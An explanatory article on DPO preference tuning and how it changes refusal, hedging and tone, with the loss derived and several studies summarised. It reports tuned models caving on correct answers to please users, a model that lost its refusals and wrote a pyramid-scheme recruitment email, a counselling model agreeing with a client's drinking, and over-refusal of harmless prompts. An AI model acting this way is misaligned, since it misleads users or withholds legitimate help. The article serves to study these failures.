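# Preference-tuning profiles and their effect on refusal, uncertainty and tone in language models

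## Preference tuning, preference profiles and the three behaviours they change

Preference tuning is a stage in making a chat model. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions, give it pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the better one more likely. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers mostly use preference tuning for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and style, but it also changes when the model refuses a request, how it expresses doubt and how it addresses people. Some of these changes are deliberate, while others come from differences between the two answers that nobody had in mind when labelling them.

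### How a chat model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given a question about the capital of Italy may produce more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

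In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with about nine million such examples from 17 public datasets. After SFT the model answers questions, but the SFT data contain only answers to copy and don't mark one passable answer as better than another.

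Preference tuning supplies that comparison by training a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one chosen and the other rejected. A person, another model or a simple rule about where the answers came from can make the choice.

Preference tuning takes much less time than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and checkpoints at every stage. Pretraining took about 47 days and everything afterwards about nine. A full set of trial DPO runs took about 18 hours. A developer who dislikes how a model talks can therefore retune it many times in a small fraction of the time it took to train.

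### From reward models to DPO

Learning from comparisons is older than chat models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and OpenAI later applied the method to text. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) widely known. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, labellers wrote sample answers for the first round of training, people then ranked answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated the language model using scores derived from the rankings. The overview also describes an "alignment tax", a side effect of preference training that lowers scores on other tasks. Mixing some pretraining back in reduced the drop in scores.

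The scores in RLHF come from a reward model, a second network that developers train to reproduce human choices. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once for RLHF and two for DPO.

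Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in 2023, showing that the language model's own probabilities can replace the separate reward model. Developers can therefore train directly on the pairs, without a reinforcement learning loop. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

Xiao and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of this shortcut. A reward model can reduce the effect of mislabelled pairs and apply general preferences to unfamiliar prompts. DPO is more sensitive to noise and does worse on prompts unlike those in its data. In its standard form, it also learns from a fixed set of pairs, with no new answers added during training. Its weakness on unfamiliar prompts is a concern for refusals, because the prompts that cause trouble in use are often ones that nobody thought to put in the training set.

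### Where DPO stands now

DPO is now one of several training stages, and much of the other training uses reinforcement learning. *PaperGym* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning. In this method, a program checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, and the model trains on the result. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of a modern recipe, and Olmo 3 uses them in that order.

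Other developers use different stages or put them in a different order. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online form of DPO, in which the model generates new pairs of answers during training and a reward model ranks them. This brings back the reward model that DPO had removed. Mistral's reasoning models go through this stage last, after reinforcement learning, to improve their conversation. The Rufus-Air recipe has no DPO stage. It runs six rounds of reinforcement learning and ends with RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because they think the real risk of a model gaming its score comes from preference rewards on open-ended answers. That final stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes directly from SFT to verifiable rewards, explaining that a program can check every prompt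 in its training data.

So developers still use preference tuning where quality is a matter of judgement, and DPO is a common method, though far from the only one. These recipes are all ones that developers chose to publish, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the largest commercial models rely on DPO.

Companies can also run DPO on a model that someone else built. Microsoft (2026) promotes it to customers as a way to adjust safety, helpfulness or style. OpenAI has sold the same service but gave notice on 7 May 2026 that it is closing it (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). The platform no longer takes new users, but eligible existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027 (OpenAI, *Direct preference optimization*).

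### What a preference profile is

The field has no standard name for everything a developer chooses when preference-tuning a model. Its vocabulary is generally loose. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, point out that even "fine-tuning" covers several different operations. Here, "preference profile" is a working term for a named set of preference data, labelling rules, loss (the formula that training minimises) and settings, along with any switch that selects the profile when the model is used.

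A tutorial in OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) contains a small but complete example of a preference profile. An invented company, Good Vibes Corp, wants an upbeat customer-service assistant. The data are 500 customer questions, 400 of them for training. The tutorial's script has the same model answer each question twice, instructing it once to be outrageously friendly and once to be terse, with no empathy or politeness. The labelling rule is that the friendly answer always wins. Training uses the DPO loss, and the settings include two passes through the data and a beta of 0.1. Beta sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference model. The profile has no switch, so every customer gets the friendly voice. Changing the rule or the beta would make a different profile, even with the same 500 questions.

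Three other ways of steering a model can produce behaviour that looks the same from a user's chair.

| Method | What it changes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions placed ahead of the conversation; the weights stay as they were | Its writer can read all of it. Users usually cannot, though some developers publish theirs |
| Output filter | What reaches the user after the model has produced an answer | The operator can read its rules and logs. A user may notice a blocked or replaced answer |
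| Ordinary fine-tuning (SFT) | The weights, through imitation of good answers | Anyone with the training data can read the examples. Users see only behaviour |
| Preference profile | The weights, through comparison of better and worse answers | Anyone with the data and rules can read them. Users see only behaviour |

A system prompt or a filter is easy to undo because removing it leaves the model unchanged. A profile stays in the weights until somebody loads different ones. These categories sometimes overlap, since a system prompt can select a profile.

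SFT and a preference profile are harder to tell apart, and vendors classify DPO as fine-tuning. The difference is that preference tuning also uses rejected answers, and this affects how the model behaves. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. When they instead trained the SFT model to imitate the chosen answers alone, the rate rose less than half as much.

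Their work also shows that being able to read the preference pairs is of limited use. The DPO set held about 260,000 pairs. A text search found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. Someone reading the pairs one by one would have had no obvious reason to expect the result.

### The three behaviours

Measuring refusal requires two rates. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmless prompts, among them "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?", and 100 harmful ones, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's email. If the model refuses 10 of the harmless prompts and 90 of the harmful ones, its benign refusal rate, B, is 5% and its harmful-prompt refusal rate, H, is 90%. Together, B and H make one operating point. H means little on its own, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%. The 10 harmful prompts that the model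 didn't refuse did not necessarily lead to harmful help, since an answer may be useless or may only give advice on choosing passwords.

Uncertainty handling is what a model does when it might be wrong. For example, a user might ask when the village hall was built. "Probably in the 1920s" is hedging, which means wording that marks a claim as uncertain. "1926, and I'm about 70% sure" gives a stated confidence, and "I don't know" is abstention. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about seven in ten of its "70% sure" answers are right. Training can remove "probably" from a model's answers without making any more of them correct. Abstention is easy to confuse with refusal, because "I can't help with that" may mean that the model lacks the answer or that it treats the request as harmful. A careless tester will count both towards B.

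Tone covers warmth, directness and deference. Suppose a user shares a job application addressed to the wrong company. A direct reply is "You've named the wrong company in line one." A warm one praises the opening, then mentions the name. A deferential one is "It's entirely up to you, but you may want to check the company name." All three alert the user to the mistake. "Looks great, send it!" is sycophantic because it changes the content to suit what the user wants to hear. Blank and colleagues draw a related distinction between sycophantic praise, which is excessive flattery, and sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer to side with the user. Flattery is irritating, but it is still a matter of tone if the answer is accurate.

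### One question, three profiles

The three behaviours occur together in real answers. Suppose a user asks, "I've had a cold for four days and there's some amoxicillin left from last year. Should I take it?" The medical knowledge here is settled. Viruses cause colds, amoxicillin is an antibiotic that acts on bacteria, and people should not treat themselves with leftover antibiotics. But the model cannot know whether the person really has a cold.

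Under an invented cautious profile, the chosen answer is: "I'm not able to advise on prescription medicines. Antibiotics may not be suitable for every illness. Please consult a doctor or pharmacist."

Under a direct profile it is: "No. Colds are viral and amoxicillin only works on bacteria. Take the leftovers back to a pharmacy."

Under a warm profile, the reply is, "Four days of that is miserable, and I can see why the packet is tempting. It won't help with a cold, though, because colds are viral. If you get worse or feel short of breath, please ring your doctor."

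Suppose a labeller marks the cautious answer as chosen and the direct one as rejected, only because they believe software should not give medical advice. The pair does not record that reason. Standard DPO compares entire answers, as Xiao and colleagues note, so training favours everything that distinguishes the cautious answer: the refusal, the "may not" attached to a fact that needs no hedge, and the impersonal tone. After training on thousands of such pairs, we would expect B to rise on medical questions, hedges to spread to claims that don't need them, and the tone to become more impersonal.

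Swapping the labels reverses all three pressures. The direct answer is more useful, but it leaves out the one doubt worth mentioning, that the illness may not be a cold. A model that has learned to answer where it used to decline could also start answering harmful prompts, in which case H would fall along with B.

The warm answer also differs from the cautious one in all three behaviours. It answers the question, is firm about the virus but careful about the patient, and is kind. The risk is that labellers will reward whatever makes the user feel understood. Some chosen answers would then read "You know your own body, so if it helped last time it may be worth a try", and the profile would start to train sycophancy.

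Examples meant only to illustrate tone can also differ in how much uncertainty they express. One rejected answer in OpenAI's guide begins "Just reboot it, I guess", while the polite answer paired with it gives firm instructions. A developer who trains on that pair to teach courtesy also marks the hedged answer as worse.

Blank and colleagues measured such side effects in a real model, Olmo 3, by running a version of the label swap. They used the part of its data in which a large model had written every chosen answer and a very small one every rejected answer. The tuned model abandoned correct answers under pressure 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the labels reversed, though a model trained to prefer the very small model's answers is presumably worse in other ways.

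## How the DPO loss turns pairs of answers into behaviour

Swapping the labels in Olmo 3's data changed how often the model caved in, although none of the labels were about caving in. The formula that DPO minimises explains how this can happen. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from RLHF in a few steps of algebra, starting from a mathematical model of how people choose between answers.

### From choices to rewards

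Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer, and suppose that every answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, for how much raters like it. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, gives the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

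The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the predicted preference, so comparisons can show that one answer is better than another but not that both are bad. The formula also doesn't account for why raters disagree. If 73% of votes favour a refusal, the reward gap is 1 whether every rater was slightly unsure or a cautious majority outvoted the rest.

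### The price of leaving the reference model

The RLHF objective sets the reward against a price for drifting from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the answers that the model in training produces. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over those same answers, with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the model in training gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The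 coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. For any one prompt, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and the following distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal model. $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over every possible answer, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

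### Beta as a dial

Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and raters prefer the refusal 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. For simplicity, assume that all refusals are equally good and that all other answers are equally good. The reference model's odds of refusing are 1 to 9, and the solution above multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$.

With beta at 1, the multiplier is 2.7 and the refusal rate rises to about 23%. At 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4 and the rate is 45%. At 0.25, the multiplier is 55 and the rate is 86%. A very large beta would leave the rate at 10%.

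A lower beta can therefore make the model follow a moderate preference almost every time. More than a quarter of the raters in this example wanted an answer, but at a beta of 0.25 the model gives one only 14% of the time. At 0.1, the value in OpenAI's Good Vibes tutorial, the calculated refusal rate is above 99.9%. If the prompt is harmless, all of that increase is added to B.

### Removing the reward model

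Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains expresses the raters' choices through the probabilities of two language models. The next step is to replace the ideal $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$, the model with trainable weights $\theta$. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, which is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ minus $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Making the recorded choices as likely as possible then gives the DPO loss:

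$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (the winner), the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser), and the average now runs over the preference pairs. An answer's implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(y)$. At the start the two models are identical and both implicit rewards are zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The loss falls towards zero as the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward grows.

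The gradient shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise a quantity fastest. Each training step moves against the gradient of the loss, which pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows if the model gets the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks once the chosen answer leads. If the chosen answer has gained 20 units of log-probability on the rejected one, the weight is still 0.12 at a beta of 0.1, but at 0.5 it is below 0.0001 and the pair has almost no further effect on training. When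 Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

The weighting doesn't distinguish mislabelled pairs from difficult ones, so mislabelled pairs keep getting a large weight. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for three passes over safety pairs. A few pairs with large gradients accounted for a growing share of each update, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or got worse.

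### Why real training misses the calculated optimum

The refusal rates of 23%, 45% and 86% depend on two assumptions that are false in practice: that the raters' true split is known during training, and that training can set every answer's probability freely.

If 100 raters judged the same two answers and split 73 to 27, the pushes in both directions would balance at a log-probability gap of $1/\beta$, as the theory requires. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule for one training step: an answer's probability rises when it wins more often than the model's current probabilities imply. But most preference pairs carry a single label, so the chosen answer has won every recorded comparison, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. Where training ends up depends on beta, the learning rate and the number of passes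 through the data, so developers have to measure the effect of a beta setting.

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on a pair about amoxicillin can also change its answers to other medical questions. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis that found DPO depends strongly on the SFT model it starts from. When the pairs came from an unavailable model, Rafailov and colleagues first trained their reference model to imitate the chosen answers, which reduced the mismatch between the two models.

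### The loss depends only on the gap

The DPO loss depends on how much training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. If beta is 0.1 and training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the gap grows by 5, beta times that growth is 0.5, and the loss is 0.474. The chosen answer is then about seven times as likely as before. The loss is also 0.474 if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 4 and the rejected answer's by 9, although the chosen answer then keeps less than a fiftieth of its original probability.

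DPO can lower the probabilities of both answers in a pair. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which no labeller compared. This is called likelihood displacement, and it is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency of DPO to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero.

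Part of the reason is that an answer's probability is easier to lower than to raise. *BPO* (2025) points out that boosting almost any other token makes a rejected answer less likely, whereas making a chosen answer more likely requires boosting particular tokens in particular places. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the loss uses the logarithm of the probability, so small absolute changes in an already small probability can change the loss a lot. A drop from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.25, so the rejected answer can come to dominate training. Both arguments explain why the rejected answer's probability falls so far, but they explain less clearly why the chosen answer's probability should fall with it, or where the lost probability goes.

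### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) addressed those two questions in *Unintentional Unalignment* and coined the term "likelihood displacement". They call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

Their first experiment used a single prompt and answers of one token. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers briefly fine-tuned three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) on the preferred tokens, then ran 100 steps of DPO with a beta of 0.1. They did ten runs for each pair of tokens, with randomly chosen prompts, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

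In these experiments, the chosen token always lost probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at worst, although the gains went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply.

The second result is a little less alarming because the reversal of meaning was often temporary or occasional in these small tests. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers after five steps in all eight retained runs, with an average gain of 0.40, but variants of "no" had replaced it by step 25. In Gemma-2B, with the same pair of tokens, words of agreement were among the biggest early gainers in at most three runs out of ten.

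Razin and colleagues explain it by how a model picks its next token. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has a list, the unembedding. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are alike, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common.

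An invented example with two entries per token, one for agreement and one for plainness, shows the problem. Let "No" be (−1, 0.5), "Never" (−1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" (1, 0.5). Then "No" minus "Never" is (0.2, 1). Moving the hidden embedding in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 0.7 and the score of "No" by only 0.3. The labeller wanted a plainer way of disagreeing, but the subtraction cancels the disagreement that the two answers share and leaves mostly the plainness.

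Ren and Sutherland's earlier explanation was that lowering a rejected answer's probability shifts that probability to whichever output was already most likely. Razin and colleagues proved that in the simplified setting behind that account, where the hidden embedding stays fixed, the chosen answer never loses probability, because the upward push on that answer offsets this shift. Changes in the hidden embedding must therefore be part of the explanation. Razin and colleagues' own theory is also simplified, since it describes the change at one instant and leaves out the network that computes the embeddings.

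For answers longer than one token, they turned the theory into a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings the model produces as it processes the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the multiply-and-add operation described above, and the last term is the inner product of $H_w$ with itself. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly.

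To test the score, the researchers sorted pairs from two public preference sets by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, one of the sets, the probability of the chosen answers always fell further in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. A model can represent two answers similarly even when they share few words, and the number of edits separating the two texts, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, barely predicted how the probability changed.

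### How training on refusals removed refusals

In the experiment most relevant to preference profiles, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more harmful prompts. They used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and kept 15% for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. If exactly one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. The researchers then ran one pass of DPO with a beta of 0.1.

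Refusals fell sharply. On the training prompts, H dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training had no competing aim, such as keeping the models helpful.

The models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Llama had declined twice in almost the same words, each time offering to help with something else. After training on such pairs, it wrote the email. Like "No" and "Never", the two answers differed only in how they refused, and training against one refusal also weakened others like it.

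When the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, H fell about as far as it had with the full data. It also fell about that far when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause of the drop.

They tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. The second used "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which people had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

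| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen answers, Gemma | The same, Llama | Effect on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with an added SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rise, larger than with the SFT term |

Surprisingly, the models in the last row refused more often even though the chosen answers still lost a great deal of probability, presumably because that probability moved to other refusals. A developer who watched only the chosen answers' log-probability would have judged this run nearly as bad as the first. A drop in that log-probability can indicate displacement, but developers need to check what the model now writes to find out whether the displacement is harmful.

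The filter also kept only 5% of about 370 training pairs, or roughly 18. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. The researchers trained at the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began. For the full set of pairs, this was 50 times the rate in their single-token runs and five times the rate they chose for the gold pairs. A lower rate might have done less damage.

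Razin and colleagues do not claim that this happens every time, and Liu and colleagues provide a counterexample. They ran DPO on about 27,000 pairs with safety labels, starting from models that had not been through safety training with RLHF. An automatic judge classed 67.5% of the original Llama-3-8B's answers to test prompts as unsafe, compared with 69.9% after SFT and 26.6% after DPO. Harmful answers are not the complement of H, so the two experiments do not measure quite the same thing, but DPO on safety pairs clearly can make a model safer. The risk of refusal erosion is greatest when a model already refuses most of the time and generates its own pairs, because most pairs will then contain two refusals. The section on refusals covers how often refusal erosion occurs in published models.

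### Why style and length come along

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. DPO pushes this sum up for the chosen answer and down for the rejected one. If both answers open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly. After the answers diverge, DPO trains on every token, including those in greetings and bullet points.

Models learn stock phrases especially easily this way. If thousands of chosen answers begin with "Great question!" and few rejected ones do, training pushes the model towards that phrase thousands of times. The facts in those answers differ from prompt to prompt, so the pushes towards them are less likely to add up. This helps explain how Olmo 3 could pick up a habit that appeared in almost none of its pairs, since it could learn any consistent difference between the two models that wrote its chosen and rejected answers.

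Length is another consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. Xiao and colleagues list length and style among the shortcuts that let a model satisfy the loss without doing what the raters wanted. Sometimes the labels themselves favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, when simply asked which summary was better, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Length also affects displacement, because the pairs with the highest CHES scores tended to have a rejected answer longer than the chosen one.

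### Pairs the model would never produce

Some pairs may have little effect on behaviour, however clearly the answers differ. If both answers come from another company's model, in a style that the model in training never uses, DPO can widen the gap between their log-probabilities and reduce the loss while the model goes on answering as before. Beta does not help, because the optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, and a very small probability can remain negligible after a large increase. For example, adding 20 to an answer's log-probability makes it nearly 500 million times as likely, but an answer that started at one in a billion billion billion will still almost never appear. Such a pair affects behaviour only if the change spreads to answers that the model does give.

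Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, notes that preference data often come from stronger teacher models, and that DPO does not use the answer the reference model would have given. Sun added that answer to the loss, with a penalty that applies only while the model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an automatic judge, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 41.8% under plain DPO to 46.4% for one model, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for another. These gains suggest that training on the stored pairs had left some of the model's own habits unchanged. Sun did not test safety or factual accuracy.

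DPO can still work well on pairs of answers that the model being trained didn't write. Razin and colleagues took their gold answers from a range of other models, and training on them made the chosen refusals more likely. Mistral's online DPO avoids the difficulty of using outside answers by drawing new pairs from the model as it trains.

### What the main variants change

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss. Four that often appear in training recipes are IPO (identity preference optimisation), KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and SimPO (simple preference optimisation).

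| Variant | What it changes | What that does to control |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ (tau) is a setting | Training has a place to stop. With tau at 0.1 the target is a gap of 5, and a larger gap raises the loss again |
| KTO | Uses single answers marked good or bad in place of pairs | Developers can weight good and bad examples separately and need no second answer to the same prompt |
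| ORPO | Combines SFT and preference training in one stage, without a reference model | The SFT part supports the chosen answers directly, but no beta ties the model to its starting point |
| SimPO | Compares average log-probability per token, drops the reference model and asks for a minimum lead | Length has less influence. Only the training settings, such as the learning rate, limit how far the model drifts |

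The choice of variant can matter less than these descriptions suggest. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 26.8% of Llama-3-8B's answers were unsafe after IPO, compared with 26.6% after DPO. SimPO had a modest effect on length in Sun's comparison, where its answers were about 8% shorter on average than DPO's.

Changing the loss does not necessarily prevent displacement either. IPO also constrains only the gap, and when Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment with it, the probability of the chosen answers fell even further than under DPO. *Suan* (2026) attributes displacement to the gradients that most direct methods share. It also describes SafeDPO, which swaps the labels whenever the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. This corrects one kind of labelling mistake but would not help when both answers are refusals.

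Other researchers have tried to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling or to limit how strongly training pushes down the rejected one's. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen answer's probability drops below its original level, but *Rethinking DPO* argues that above that level the method has the same weakness as DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the push on a rejected answer according to how probable the two answers currently are. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for direct methods. It proposes testing small changes to the model and favouring those that raise the chosen answer's probability while lowering the rejected one's, which makes both movements an explicit requirement.

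## How a profile is built, adjusted and switched

Choosing a loss is a small part of making a profile. Developers also decide which pairs to train on, how hard to train, and whether anyone can change the result afterwards. The mix of pairs, beta and the learning rate take effect during training, and the finished model has one fixed behaviour. With separate adapters, blending or switchable models, the behaviour can still be adjusted while the model is in use.

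### A separate adapter for each profile

The simplest way to offer several profiles is to run DPO once for each, always from the same reference model, and keep every result. Full copies of a large model take up a lot of storage, so developers often train adapters instead. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. The model adds the product of the two to the original weights. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The operator loads a different adapter to switch profiles, or removes the adapter to return to the reference model.

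Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, trained adapters of this rank for chatbots that play a counsellor, and each run took well under an hour on one graphics processor. Each adapted model still has to be tested separately, because every adapter produces a different operating point. An adapter also fits only the model it was trained on, and the same training method can fail on another model. Training in a 16-bit number format worked for Qwen3-8B, but with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the numbers overflowed within a few steps and the models' output collapsed, so both needed 32-bit training.

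### The mix of pairs as a dial

A developer can also keep a single profile and vary the proportions of different kinds of pair in its data. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of doing this in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as heavy drinking. When a client argues against change, the counsellor should accept the client's view and still keep the subject open. Counsellors can fail by giving in ("capitulation" in the study) or by arguing and lecturing ("confrontation").

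The researchers took 452 moments of client resistance from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 expert-labelled transcripts. They used 298 for training and 142, on different topics, for testing. The chosen answers were good counselling replies, and the rejected answers were confrontations, capitulations or a mixture of the two. The researchers adjusted the profile by changing the share of confrontations among the rejected answers, and kept beta at 0.5.

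A judge model then compared each tuned model's reply with the original model's reply to the same client. It picked the one that better kept the session's goal alive (goal persistence) and, separately, the one that better honoured the client's autonomy (relational attunement). Ties counted as half a win, so 50% means no change. These are the win rates for Qwen3-8B:

| Confrontations among the rejected answers | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
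|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 53.2% |
| 25% | 45.8% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| 75% | 40.8% | 59.5% |
| All (three runs pooled) | 40.0% | 60.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no mix of rejected answers gained attunement without losing persistence, and the figures broadly support this. When the rejected answers include no confrontations, both scores are slightly above 50%, but neither differs reliably from 50%. The paper describes both curves as moving steadily in opposite directions, although attunement dips slightly at the 25% setting. Each run has a margin of about eight points either way, so the dip means little, and only the bottom two rows show both shifts clearly. The intermediate runs also appear to have used 996 pairs, compared with 499 and 527 at the two ends, so the amount of data may have changed along with the mix.

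In one test conversation, a client said they had five or six beers over a whole evening. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it. The model trained against confrontation replied, "That's a good point", and agreed that how the client drank mattered more than the total. Across the test set, the share of Qwen3 replies with directive phrases such as "you should" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%.

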